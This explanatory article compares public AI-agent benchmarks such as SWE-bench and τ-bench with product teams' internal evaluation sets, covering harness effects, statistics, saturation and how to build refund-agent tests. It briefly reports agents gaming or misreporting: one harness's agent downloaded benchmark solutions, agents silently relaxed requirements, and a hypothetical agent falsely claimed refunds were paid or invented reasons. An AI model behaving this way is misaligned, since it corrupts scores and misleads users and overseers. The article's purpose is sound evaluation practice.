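# Public benchmarks and internal evaluation sets in building AI products

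## What a public benchmark and an internal evaluation set are

A public benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a grading method that different groups use to compare the AI systems they build. An internal evaluation set belongs to one product team, which draws the tasks from its own product and changes them as the product changes. Teams use both to test AI agents, which are language models running inside software that lets them take actions such as editing files or issuing refunds.

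Anyone who builds on a language model can look up its public benchmark scores in a minute, but finding out whether the finished product serves its users well takes longer, even for the company that made the model. In February 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used public benchmark of software repairs, was 80.9%, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). A few weeks later, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, began to complain that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes. On March 4 the company lowered the default setting for how long the model reasons, because long pauses made the program look frozen. On March 26 it shipped a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had once been idle for more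 than an hour, which made the agent seem forgetful. On April 16 it added an instruction to keep replies short, which turned out to hurt the quality of the code.

All three faults were in the product around the model, so a public score for the model would not have shown them. The company's own tests also missed them at first. The instruction about short replies went through several weeks of internal testing with no visible loss, and only a broader set of tests, run during the investigation, showed a drop of 3% on one evaluation. Anthropic says users who sent in specific, reproducible examples made the repairs possible.

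### Tasks, trials and graders

Both kinds of test have the same parts, which Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines. A *task* is one test with defined inputs and success criteria. A *trial* is one attempt at a task. Because a language model's output varies from run to run, testers often run several trials of each task. The *transcript* is the complete record of a trial, including messages, tool calls and intermediate results. The *outcome* is the state of the environment at the end of the trial. What an agent says in the transcript may not match the outcome. For example, a flight-booking agent may tell a customer that it has booked a seat when the airline's database holds no reservation.

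A *grader* decides whether a trial succeeded. Some graders are code, such as a script that looks for the reservation in the database. Others are people or *LLM judges*, which are language models instructed to grade. The *pass rate* is the share of trials that the grader marks as successful.

An evaluation always tests a model together with its *agent harness*, the software that gives the model tools and instructions and runs it in a loop. The model proposes an action, the harness carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next action. Claude Code is one such harness. The same model can get quite different pass rates in different harnesses.

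Public benchmarks and internal evaluation sets are both forms of *offline evaluation*, which means testing on stored tasks without real users. A team can do it before release and as often as it likes, and a failure by the agent harms no users. *Online evaluation* measures live use, usually through an A/B test, in which a company gives different users different versions of a product at the same time and compares the results. To measure what semantic search (search by meaning) contributed to Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, its makers removed the search tool in a controlled experiment on live traffic. Jain reports in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* that the gain from the tool was largest for questions about large codebases. Anthropic notes that an A/B test needs enough users and takes days or weeks to give a clear answer.

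### Where shared tests came from

Benchmarks began as measures of computer hardware that helped buyers choose between machines, according to *More than Marketing?* (2024). The first one in machine learning dates from 1959, when Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky at Bell Labs scanned letters and digits from 50 writers onto punch cards. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), the two men could not reproduce the results that Woody Bledsoe, at Sandia Labs, had published for a recognition method. Bledsoe asked for their data, tuned the method on 40 of the writers, tested it on the other 10, and got about 60% of the characters wrong. Chao Kong Chow, at the Burroughs Corporation, then used the same split and got 41.7% wrong. Because Bledsoe and Chow used the same data and split, their error rates could be compared, unlike figures from separate private datasets. The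 practice spread in the late 1980s through DARPA, the US military's research agency, which had funded a lot of AI work that fell short of its promises. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) describes how DARPA adopted the Common Task Framework: a concrete problem, public data for building a solution, and scoring on data that the builders had not seen. Funders could now measure what they were paying for. Researchers could also learn whether an idea worked without waiting for an official evaluation, and some who had objected to two tests a year ended up testing themselves hourly.

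*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) defines a benchmark as a dataset and a metric that a community of researchers has adopted as a shared framework for comparing methods. SWE-bench, which tests coding agents, and τ-bench, which tests customer service agents, both meet this definition.

### SWE-bench and SWE-bench Verified

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark built from GitHub, a site where many open-source projects keep their code. Users report bugs or request features by opening an *issue*, a written report. A programmer with a solution submits a *pull request*, a proposed set of edits that often includes new tests to show that the fix works. The project's maintainers merge the edits they accept. A merged pull request can therefore supply a problem, a known solution and a way to check other solutions.

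The team collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. It kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's test files. It then ran each pull request's tests before and after applying the fix. It discarded pull requests that would not install or run, and those in which no test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks.

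A trial goes as follows:

1. The agent receives the text of the issue and the codebase as it stood before the fix. It sees neither the tests nor the human solution.
2. The agent edits the code and hands in a *patch*, a file that lists the lines to add and remove.
3. The grader applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. *Fail-to-pass* tests failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they check whether the problem has gone. *Pass-to-pass* tests passed both before and after, so they check whether the patch has broken anything else.
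4. The trial passes only if every test in both groups passes.

The score is the percentage of tasks the agent resolves. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example of a sound task, taken from SymPy, an algebra library. The issue describes how the function `kernS` crashes on `(2*x)/(x-1)` because the code uses a variable before giving it a value. The hidden fail-to-pass test runs the function on the same expression and checks the result. The agent's patch can differ from the human one as long as the tests pass.

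Much of the difficulty is finding the right place to change. The average codebase in SWE-bench has 438,000 lines in about 3,000 files, and the human fix touches about 33 lines. In the first experiments, Jimenez and colleagues used a keyword search to pick out files, and the model wrote a patch from what it was shown, without the use of agents. Claude 2, the best model in those tests, resolved 1.96% of the tasks.

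SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 SWE-bench tasks that OpenAI released with the benchmark's creators in August 2024, after finding that some of the original tasks were unfair or impossible. OpenAI recruited 93 developers experienced in Python to review 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks. Three developers separately checked each task for two problems, an issue description that said too little for someone to solve it and fail-to-pass tests that would reject valid solutions, and graded each problem from 0 (none) to 3 (severe). OpenAI removed a task if any of the three gave either problem a 2 or 3. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, leaving roughly 540. From these, OpenAI included as many tasks requiring more than an hour's work as it could, then filled the remaining places at random.

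Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, report that 87% of the tasks are bug fixes, that nearly half come from a single project, the web framework Django, and that an experienced engineer could finish about 90% of them in under an hour. They also show that scores depend on the harness, with OpenAI's GPT-4o resolving 23% of the tasks in one harness and 33.2% in another. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, citing faulty tests and leaked solutions, but many coding tests still follow the benchmark's method of construction and grading.

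### τ-bench

A coding agent can work alone from a written report, but a support agent has to get the facts from a customer while staying within company rules. *τ-bench* (pronounced "tau-bench") tests this by simulation. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) developed it at Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. A language model plays the customer, following instructions that state what the customer wants. The agent under test has a written policy and tools for reading and changing a database of, say, orders and accounts. The benchmark has 115 tasks set in a shop and 50 at an airline.

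Suppose the customer wants to return part of a delivered order and know how much the refund will be. The agent has to establish who the customer is, find the order, check that the policy allows the return, enter it and state the amount. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) sets out the two conditions that the grader checks, regardless of the route the conversation took. The final state of the database must be identical to the one correct state recorded in advance for the task, and the agent's replies must contain all the information the task requires, which a program checks by searching for the expected text. An agent fails the first condition if it promises the return but never enters it, or if it enters a return for the wrong item.

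A customer-service agent that gets a request right on Monday and wrong on Tuesday is a problem for the company that runs it, and a plain pass rate can hide this. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced a second measure, *pass^k* (read "pass hat k"), the probability that all of k trials at a task succeed. If an agent passes a given task with probability *p*, and the trials are independent, then

pass^k = *p*^k

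for that task, and the benchmark reports the average over all tasks. An agent that succeeds three times in four has a pass^3 of 0.75³, or about 42%. The order of the steps matters, because averaging comes after raising to the power. Take two agents with the same pass rate of 50%. One always passes half of the tasks and always fails the rest; the other has an even chance on every task. Over four trials the first agent's pass^4 is still 50%, and the second agent's is about 6%.

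A successor, τ²-bench, adds a telecom setting in which the simulated customer also has tools and the agent must guide the customer through some of the steps. *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) found that agents did markedly worse in this setting than when they controlled everything themselves.

### How an internal evaluation set differs

Cursor's internal evaluation set, CursorBench, has the same parts as SWE-bench, but its tasks come from the sessions of Cursor's own engineers, and many involve code that the company has never published. Jain describes a tool that traces finished code back to the request that led an agent to write it, which gives the team a real request paired with a solution that a developer accepted. The requests are short and often vague. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* describes one in which the user pastes in an error report and adds only the word "fix". In another,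 the user blames the wrong part of the program, and the test is whether the agent notices. Many different answers to such requests could be right, so fixed tests like those of SWE-bench would suit them badly, and Cursor uses agents as graders instead.

| | Public benchmark | Internal evaluation set |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To compare systems from different groups on equal terms | To decide whether a new model, prompt or feature improves one product |
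| Source of tasks | Public material, as in SWE-bench, or scenarios that the authors write, as in τ-bench | The product's own sessions, bug reports and support requests |
| Who sees the tasks | Usually anyone who downloads them | The product team |
| How often they change | Rarely, since old and new scores must stay comparable; a revision usually gets a new name | Whenever the product or its users' habits change; every few months at Cursor |
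| Who acts on the result | Model developers, researchers and prospective customers | The team that owns the product |

CursorBench is a borderline case. Cursor now publishes a leaderboard of its scores, and the research group Epoch AI reproduces them alongside those of ordinary benchmarks, so outsiders can use the results to compare models. But Cursor still chooses the tasks from its own product and replaces them when it sees fit, which makes CursorBench an internal evaluation set with public scores.

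## How a public benchmark compares agents at a given date

A reader can compare two scores on a public benchmark only if the system tested was the only difference between the two tests. The benchmark supplies the tasks and the grader, so those are easy to keep the same. Testers also have to use the same harness, *reasoning effort* (a setting for how long the model works through a problem before it acts), limit on time or steps, memory and processors for the agent, and date.

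*SWE-Serve* (2026), a benchmark of 53 tasks drawn from software that runs language models for many users at once, shows how much a comparison of agents has to specify. Its 11 models all worked in the same version of a plain harness called mini-SWE-agent, without access to the public web, and had to stop after 350 steps or 210 minutes. Each model attempted each task three times, and the results list the effort setting and cost beside every score. Most published scores come with far less detail. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues surveyed nine agent benchmarks in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) and found only two on which anyone had tested at least four of their models of interest in a common harness.

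### One model in several harnesses

To fill that gap, Kapoor and colleagues built one system for running all nine benchmarks and gave most of them a standard harness that accepts any model. They ran 21,730 trials with nine models at a cost of about $40,000. In one of the benchmarks, CORE-Bench, an agent receives the code and data behind a published scientific paper, gets the code running and answers questions about the results.

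Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on CORE-Bench in late 2025, using the benchmark team's harness, CORE-Agent. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, then ran the same model in Claude Code, and it scored 78%. Carlini also found grading mistakes, which the leaderboard team describes in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. The grader had rejected some answers over tiny rounding differences, and some questions could reasonably be read in more than one way. After checking by hand, the team accepted Opus 4.5's answers on eight tasks and dropped a ninth because the data for its paper was no longer online, which raised the score to 95%. Switching to the freer harness added 36 points, and correcting the grading added 17.

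Switching from CORE-Agent to Claude Code raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 44% to 62% but lowered Opus 4.1's from 51% to 42%. The team does not know why. It suggests that Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work in Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions help weaker models but hinder stronger ones.

*Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares harnesses more systematically. It ran seven harnesses with each of three models on 350 SWE-bench-style tasks, three times each, with the same task prompt, time limit and grader. With Qwen 3.6-flash, the pass rate ranged from 38.5% in the weakest harness to 62.8% in the best. With the other two models, which scored higher overall, the spread was about 10 points. One harness, Hermes Agent, came first with all three models. Another, nanobot, was 10.3 points behind it with Qwen but only 2.1 points behind with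 DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, so subtracting a fixed number of points can't correct for the harness.

Some of these effects have little to do with intelligence. When Zheng and colleagues had a model write its patches as text, the grader could not apply 69% of them because of errors such as wrong line numbers, and the pass rate was 19.3%. When the same model in the same harness edited the files directly and the test software produced the patches, the pass rate was 71.2%.

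The evidence is mixed on whether a model always does best in its own maker's harness. In the table below, the SWE-bench Pro scores come from *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026). The data company Scale AI made SWE-bench Pro as a harder successor to SWE-bench. The Terminal-Bench scores come from that benchmark's leaderboard. Terminal-Bench tests agents on jobs done by typing commands, such as building a program from its source code. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent.

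| Benchmark | Model | Independent harness | Harness from the model's maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench, before the grading fixes | Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% (CORE-Agent) | 78% (Claude Code) |
| CORE-Bench, before the grading fixes | Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% (CORE-Agent) | 42% (Claude Code) |
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.9% (Scale AI's standard harness) | 55.4% (Claude Code) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 66.1% (Terminus 2) | 69.7% (Claude Code) |
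| SWE-Serve | Claude Opus 5 | 75.5% (mini-SWE-agent) | 69.8% (Claude Code) |
| SWE-Serve | GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.5% (mini-SWE-agent) | 73.6% (Codex) |

An earlier version of the Terminal-Bench leaderboard, which took submissions from the companies that make harnesses, had a much wider spread. *Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) lists nine entries that all used Claude Opus 4.6, with scores from 58.0% in Claude Code to 79.8% in the ForgeCode harness. The top score is less trustworthy than the rest because the Terminal-Bench team found ForgeCode's agent downloading solutions from the internet in several trials and set those trials to zero. But the second-highest score, 75.3%, was still 17 points above Claude Code's.

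Testers can deal with this in two ways. They can run every model in the same plain harness, as *SWE-Serve* does, which comes closest to comparing the models themselves. Or they can rank combinations of model and harness, which are closer to what a customer buys. The testing firm Artificial Analysis does this in its Coding Agent Index. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 67 on the index in Claude Code, GPT-5.5 scored 65 in Codex, and Composer 2.5, which Cursor trained for its own harness, scored 63 in that harness. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both scored lower than Composer when they ran in Cursor's harness. A team that has written its own harness won't find its combination on either kind of list.

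### Effort, time, memory and date

The effort setting can change which model ranks first. On CursorBench, Composer 2.5 scored 63.2%. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 scored higher at their highest effort settings (64.8% and 64.3%) but lower at their default settings (61.6% and 59.2%).

Higher effort settings usually cost more, but their benefit varies. Kapoor and colleagues compared lower and higher effort in 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark, and the higher setting did no better in 21 of them. Many of those benchmarks are small, so the result doesn't rule out a modest real gain. A year later, *SWE-Serve* found that moving Claude Opus 5 from high to maximum effort raised its pass rate from 74% to 75% and its cost per task from $9.89 to $17.40. Four models in that test had the same 64% pass rate but cost between $0.95 and $7.24 per task.

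Time limits can make a model look less capable in one harness than in another. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re moved OpenAI models from Codex to Terminus 2, the Terminal-Bench team's own harness, and pass rates fell by up to 29.9 points. The gap closed when they raised the time limit for each task, which shows that the models could do the work in either harness but needed longer in Terminus 2.

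Memory also affects scores, as Anthropic learned when its results on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official ones. Each task runs in a *container*, a sealed-off environment with set amounts of memory and processor time. Anthropic's system killed any container that exceeded its limits even for a moment, while the official system allowed brief overruns. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran one model in one harness under six settings, from strict limits to none, and the pass rate was 6 points higher with no limits than with strict ones.

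The extra memory mainly prevented crashes up to about three times the official allotment. Failures caused by the infrastructure fell from 5.8% of tasks to 2.1%, but the pass rate hardly moved, because most of the crashed trials would have failed anyway. Beyond that level, the pass rate climbed by almost 4 points, because agents could now install large packages and run heavy test suites. Loosening the limit therefore shifts the advantage from agents that write lean code to agents that use heavy tools. On SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory, raising memory to five times the baseline added only 1.54 points. Terminal-Bench has since adopted Anthropic's method for setting limits, and version 4.0 gives every task eight hours.

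The date belongs on the list because parts of the test can change without anyone deciding to change them. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replaced a model without notice and kept its name. External packages and websites also change, as happened with the CORE-Bench task whose data disappeared. Anthropic has seen pass rates vary with the time of day, perhaps because its servers are slower when busy, though it has not measured this properly.

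### How large a difference has to be

Even with all of this fixed, two scores can differ by chance. If an agent passes a share *p* of *n* tasks, then the uncertainty of its score is

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The standard error of an 80% score on 500 tasks is 1.8 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is √2 times as large, or about 2.5 points. A difference is usually treated as real only if it is at least about twice its standard error, so two agents near 80% have to be about 5 points apart to meet that standard.

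On a small benchmark, two scores must be much further apart before luck becomes an unlikely explanation. CORE-Bench had 45 tasks, so two scores near 50% would have to differ by about 21 points. Opus 4.5's gain of 36 points in Claude Code is well above that. Opus 4.1's loss of 9 points amounts to four tasks in a single run and may be luck. Snorkel AI, a data company, lists OpenAI's Astra model at 15.8% in Codex and 7.9% in ChatGPT on MBABench 2.0, which has 101 tasks in building financial spreadsheets. That is 16 tasks against 8, a gap slightly too small to pass the same test.

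The formula combines two sources of chance, which tasks are in the benchmark and how the agent does on a given run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured the second by running agents ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. An agent built on the model Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% and ranged from 61.8% to 65.0%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. For that average score, the formula gives a standard error of 2.2 points. Since variances (the squares of these figures) add up, differences between runs account for about a quarter of the total variance and the choice of tasks for the rest. Averaging ten runs would only reduce the standard error from 2.2 points to about 1.9.

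For someone who cares only about those 500 tasks, only the variation between runs matters. Single runs of two agents like this one would need to be about 3 points apart to suggest that one agent is better. Other agents varied more. Across all the set-ups that Bjarnason and colleagues tried, the best and worst of ten runs were between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart, and turning off the model's deliberate randomness did not remove the variation.

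A *paired comparison* gets more out of the same data. If two agents attempt the same tasks, an unusually hard selection lowers both scores, and comparing the agents task by task removes much of that shared effect. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends working this way. Suppose agent A passes 82% of 500 tasks and agent B passes 79%. As independent scores, they are too close to separate. But suppose also that 25 tasks were passed by A alone and 10 by B alone, while on the other 465 the agents both passed or both failed. Those 465 tasks add nothing to the difference. Writing *b* and *c* for the 25 and the 10, the difference is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, or 3 points, and

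standard error of the difference = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*

which is about 1.2 points. The difference is now two and a half times its standard error, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

The smaller standard error depends on the two agents succeeding and failing on mostly the same tasks. If their results were unrelated, they would disagree on about 157 tasks instead of 35, and the standard error would return to 2.5 points. A paired comparison also needs the result of every task, which a leaderboard of totals does not provide. Kapoor and colleagues publish their full logs, so outsiders can do the calculation.

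These formulas don't account for differences in configuration, or for developers who report the best of many attempts. Anthropic advises readers to distrust any lead of less than 3 points until they know the configurations matched.

### How quickly a comparison expires

A benchmark reaches *saturation* when the leading systems score too close to the attainable maximum for it to distinguish them. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. That gain is only slightly larger than the difference needed to tell two independent runs apart. Models may still have been improving, since a benchmark with few solvable tasks left cannot register much improvement. Anthropic gives the example of Qodo, a code-review company that was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because it tested the model on writing code in a single attempt,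 while the model's gains were on longer, more complex work.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, put this into a simple model. They measure how well a benchmark separates the leading systems by adding up a contribution from each task:

*B* = Σ *w* · φ(*θ* − *c*) · (1 − *z*)

Here *w* is the weight of the task, *θ* its difficulty, *c* the ability of the leading systems, and *z* the degree to which developers or models have already been exposed to the task, on a scale from 0 to 1. The function φ is largest when difficulty equals ability and falls as the two diverge. As *c* rises, more tasks become too easy to contribute, and *B* shrinks unless someone adds harder ones. Tasks that are far too hard also contribute nothing. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports that one model scored 67.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, 1.4% on version 3 and 0% on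 version 4. Version 2.1 was run with a different harness from the other two, but most of the drop must come from the tasks. Because the model scored 0% on version 4, that version could not have distinguished it from a much weaker one.

A harder replacement may not stay useful for long. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the successor to SWE-bench Verified. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the leading pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then withdrew the recommendation after estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

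The Terminal-Bench team now revises its benchmark continuously. It counts a task as saturated when every current model in every family the team tests solves the task five times out of five, and it removed two such tasks in version 4.0. Readers can tell from the version number whether old scores still hold. If the first digit changes, testers must run the agents again. If the second changes, they can regrade the old trials, and if only the third changes, the old scores remain valid.

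In late 2026, the top scores on older coding benchmarks are close to the maximum, while those on some newer ones are low. Morph, which sells tools for coding agents, reported in September that the best score on SWE-bench Pro was 61.5% in Scale AI's standardised runs and 89.9% among scores that developers had published themselves. The two scores come from different models, so the gap is not due only to how the tests were set up. On SWE-bench CLI, which asks for changes across several files, Snorkel AI lists Claude Opus 5.5 first with 16.6% and Gemini 4 Argon second with 16.3%. The 0.3-point difference does not establish which of the two is better.

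### What shared benchmarks are good for

One advantage of public benchmarks is that outsiders can find their faults. Carlini, who was not on the team that ran CORE-Bench, corrected a score the team had published a week earlier. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench repaired 28 of its 89 tasks for version 2.1, and work by the Chinese developer Z.AI contributed to 11 of those repairs (Terminal-Bench, 2026). Buchanan and colleagues compared 19 agents before and after the repairs. Scores rose by up to 12 points, but the order of the agents hardly changed (the rank correlation was 0.958, where 1 means an identical order). So when agents are tested under the same conditions, errors in a benchmark can make their individual scores wrong without changing their ranking much.

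Public benchmarks are cheap for a small team, which can look up existing results for free and run many benchmarks itself for a modest sum. Among the benchmarks that Kapoor and colleagues ran, the average cost of testing one agent ranged from $13 to more than $450. Zheng and colleagues chose 80 of their 350 tasks as a quick version that costs about a quarter as much to run. They tested it on six combinations of model and harness that they had not used to choose the tasks. The quick version's scores were all within 1.7 points of the full scores and ranked the six combinations in the same order.

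Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so a public score can be useful even to teams whose tasks are not in the benchmark. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) analysed the scores of leading models on a range of benchmarks and found that a single underlying factor accounted for 79.4% of the variation.

Epoch AI uses this regularity to combine many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing, to estimate the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together (*Frontier Lag*, 2026). Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be placed on the scale through other models that link their benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. *Frontier Lag* found a correlation of 0.934 between the index and ratings from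 Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) found a correlation of 0.95 across 118 model versions between the index and one built from a different set of benchmarks.

Correlations this high are easier to get when the sample includes both weak and strong models, because almost any test will rank a 2026 model above one from 2023. They are much less useful to a buyer, who is usually choosing between a few recent models with similar scores. A small change in set-up can reverse the order of such models. Claude Opus 4.6 ranks above MiniMax 2.5 on most benchmarks, but *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* reports that adding one search tool to an otherwise identical set-up swapped the two on SWE-bench Pro.

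## How a product team builds and revises its own evaluation set

Public benchmarks give a team little help in choosing between a few recent models with similar scores, and none in choosing between two versions of its own prompt. For those decisions, the team needs tasks from its own product. Anthropic advises starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, then repeating four steps: run the agent on the tasks several times, read the transcripts, change the product, and add any new failures to the set.

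As an invented example, an online shop uses an agent to handle refunds. Customers write to the agent in a chat window, and it can look up orders, pay refunds and pass cases to staff. The shop gives refunds within 30 days of delivery, and staff must approve any refund over $100.

### Finding out how the agent fails

A team can easily find its first failures in the bug tracker, the support queue and the checks that developers already run by hand before each release. But complaints are an unrepresentative sample of failures, because a customer who gets a refund after 47 days, against the rules, has no reason to complain.

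*Error analysis* is a more systematic way to look. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*, describe it in four steps:

1. Collect transcripts of real sessions.
2. Have someone who knows the subject read them and write free-form notes on whatever looks wrong. The reader concentrates on the first fault in each transcript, since early errors cause later ones.
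3. Group the notes into kinds of failure and count each kind.
4. Keep reading until new transcripts stop revealing new kinds.

*How many examples do I need for an eval?* (2026), by the same two authors, suggests using about 100 varied transcripts and having a person annotate at least the first 30 without AI help. An AI assistant can then search the rest for similar cases. *AI Evals*, a long set of questions and answers from their course, warns that if the assistant starts earlier, its guesses can bias that person.

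Suppose the shop's refund expert reads 100 conversations and finds a fault in 34. In 12, the agent told the customer the money was on its way when the payment had not yet gone through. In nine it paid a refund after the 30 days were up, in seven it refused a refund and made up a reason, and in four it tried to pay more than $100 without asking staff. In the other two, the customer wanted a tracking link and the agent had no way to get one.

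Not all of these failures need a task. If the agent's instructions left out the 30-day limit, the team should add it and see whether the failure goes away. The tracking link is a missing feature, but Husain and Shankar would still have the expert write it down, because the exercise is meant to find anything that makes the product less useful.

Each later batch should include some randomly chosen conversations, since a search for known problems rarely finds new ones. A team that has no users yet can invent conversations by listing the ways in which requests differ, such as the reason for the return, the days since delivery and the customer's mood. The team writes about 20 combinations by hand, then has a language model produce more and turn each combination into a message. These conversations can reveal failures but not how common they will be.

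Anthropic disagrees with Husain and Shankar about whether to write tests before any failures appear. Anthropic recommends *eval-driven development*, in which a team writes tasks for a planned ability before the agent has it. Husain and Shankar answer "Generally no", because a language model can fail in more ways than anyone can foresee and the team may spend its effort on failures that never happen. In practice the two positions are fairly close, since Husain and Shankar make an exception for rules that a team can state exactly in advance. The $100 limit is such a rule, but the shop would probably have found the made-up reasons for refusing only by reading.

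### Three tasks, one of which the agent should refuse

In each of the following tasks, a language model plays the customer, as in τ-bench.

| | Broken jug | Late jacket | Coffee machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation | A $42 jug arrived broken 12 days ago. | The customer no longer wants a jacket that arrived 47 days ago, and says another agent promised a refund. The shop has no record of a promise. | The customer wants to return an unopened $180 machine that arrived five days ago. |
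| Right result | The agent pays $42. | The agent refuses and gives the true reason. | The agent passes the case to staff. |
| Code grader | The database has one new refund, of $42 for the jug, and no other change. | The database has no new refund. | The database has no new refund, and the staff queue has one new case with the right order number. |
| LLM judge | Does the agent explain correctly when the money will arrive? | Does the agent give the 30-day limit as its reason, without inventing another rule? | Does the agent avoid telling the customer that the refund has already gone through? |

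By Anthropic's standard, a task is good enough if two experts working separately would reach the same verdict on an attempt at it. If the customer in the jacket task said only "I bought it last month", one expert might pass an agent that paid the refund and the other might fail it, because they interpreted "last month" differently. Giving the delivery date removes the disagreement. The agent must also be able to find out everything that the grader checks. If its instructions don't mention order numbers, it may leave the number out in the coffee machine case and fail because the instructions were incomplete.

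The team then writes a *reference solution* for each task, a known good attempt that should pass every grader. For the coffee machine, this could be a short script that looks up the order, opens a case and tells the customer what will happen next. If the graders reject it, something is wrong with the task or the graders. The team should also try a bad attempt. An agent that does nothing adds no refund to the database, so it passes the jacket task's code check, and only the judge can fail it.

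The set includes the jacket and the coffee machine because a team that tests only one side of a behaviour will end up with an agent that takes it too far. Suppose the set has 40 tasks like the jug, where the agent should pay, and 10 where it should not. The team adds an instruction to give customers the benefit of the doubt. The agent now passes 38 of the first group instead of 30, but only three of the second group instead of nine. If the set had only the first group, the team would see a jump from 75% to 95% and ship an agent that usually pays when it should not. The total for all 50 tasks also hides the problem, because it rises from 39 to 41. The team therefore has to report the two groups separately or make them about the same size.

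When Anthropic built tests for web search in its Claude chat product, it wanted the model to search for the weather but answer from memory when someone asked who founded Apple. Getting the balance right took many rounds of changes to the prompts and the tests. Agents may also tend to finish jobs they should decline. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) turned the work of seven companies into 94 test tasks. When a purchasing task had no solution that met all the requirements, the agents relaxed a requirement without saying so in most of their answers and presented a solution anyway.

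### Graders, trials and transcripts

Anthropic advises using code as a grader wherever possible, an LLM judge where code won't work, and people sparingly, as a check on the other two. It also advises grading what the agent produced rather than the steps it took, because agents often find valid approaches that the test's writers hadn't thought of. Sometimes the steps do matter, though. If an agent refunds the right customer without checking their identity, the database ends up in the right state, but the shop would still want to fail the agent. Anthropic's own sample refund task requires a call to the identity-checking tool.

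There is less agreement on how to score a partial success. Anthropic recommends partial credit, since an agent that understands the problem and identifies the customer but fails to pay is better than one that fails at once. Husain and Shankar prefer pass or fail, because people rarely agree on what separates a 3 from a 4 and tend to pick the middle of a scale when unsure. They would measure gradual progress with several yes-or-no checks and count a task as passed only if it passes them all. This keeps most of the benefit of partial credit if the team looks at the separate checks as well as the total.

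Each trial needs a fresh copy of the shop's database. If the jug refund from the first trial is still recorded in the second, the agent will rightly refuse to issue it again, and the grader will fail it. Leftover data can also help an agent. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude did better than it should have because it could read the record of code changes from earlier trials.

Repeated trials also show how reliable the agent is. If it handles the jug correctly in 75% of trials, it gets three in a row right (*pass^3*) only about 42% of the time. That is poor for a refund agent, since each customer gets one attempt. A programmer who asks for three drafts and keeps the best one cares more about *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds. For three trials, that is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%.

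With only a few trials, raising the observed pass rate to the power of k gives an estimate that is too high on average. If *c* of *n* trials succeeded, an unbiased estimate is the share of all possible groups of k trials in which every trial succeeded:

pass^k ≈ C(*c*, k) / C(*n*, k)

where C(*n*, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of *n*. An agent that passed three trials out of four gets 1/4, or 25%, for pass^3. Four trials are too few to take either figure very seriously.

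Then someone has to read the transcripts, since a score doesn't show whether the agent or the grader was at fault. Anthropic has found that when a leading model fails a task in all of many trials, the usual cause is a broken task. Suppose the refund agent always fails the jug task. The transcripts show that the agent paid $46.95 because the shop's policy also refunds the postage on broken goods. The person who wrote the task forgot the postage and left it out of the reference solution too.

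### Checking an LLM judge against people

The team can't use code to check whether the agent made up a reason for refusing the jacket refund, so it needs an LLM judge and must know how often that judge is wrong. Husain and Shankar recommend that an expert mark 100 to 200 conversations as pass or fail for each kind of failure. The team puts 10 to 20% of them in the judge's instructions as examples and uses 40 to 45% to improve those instructions. It saves the rest for a single final test, because after many rounds of changes the judge may be more accurate on the conversations that guided the changes than on new ones.

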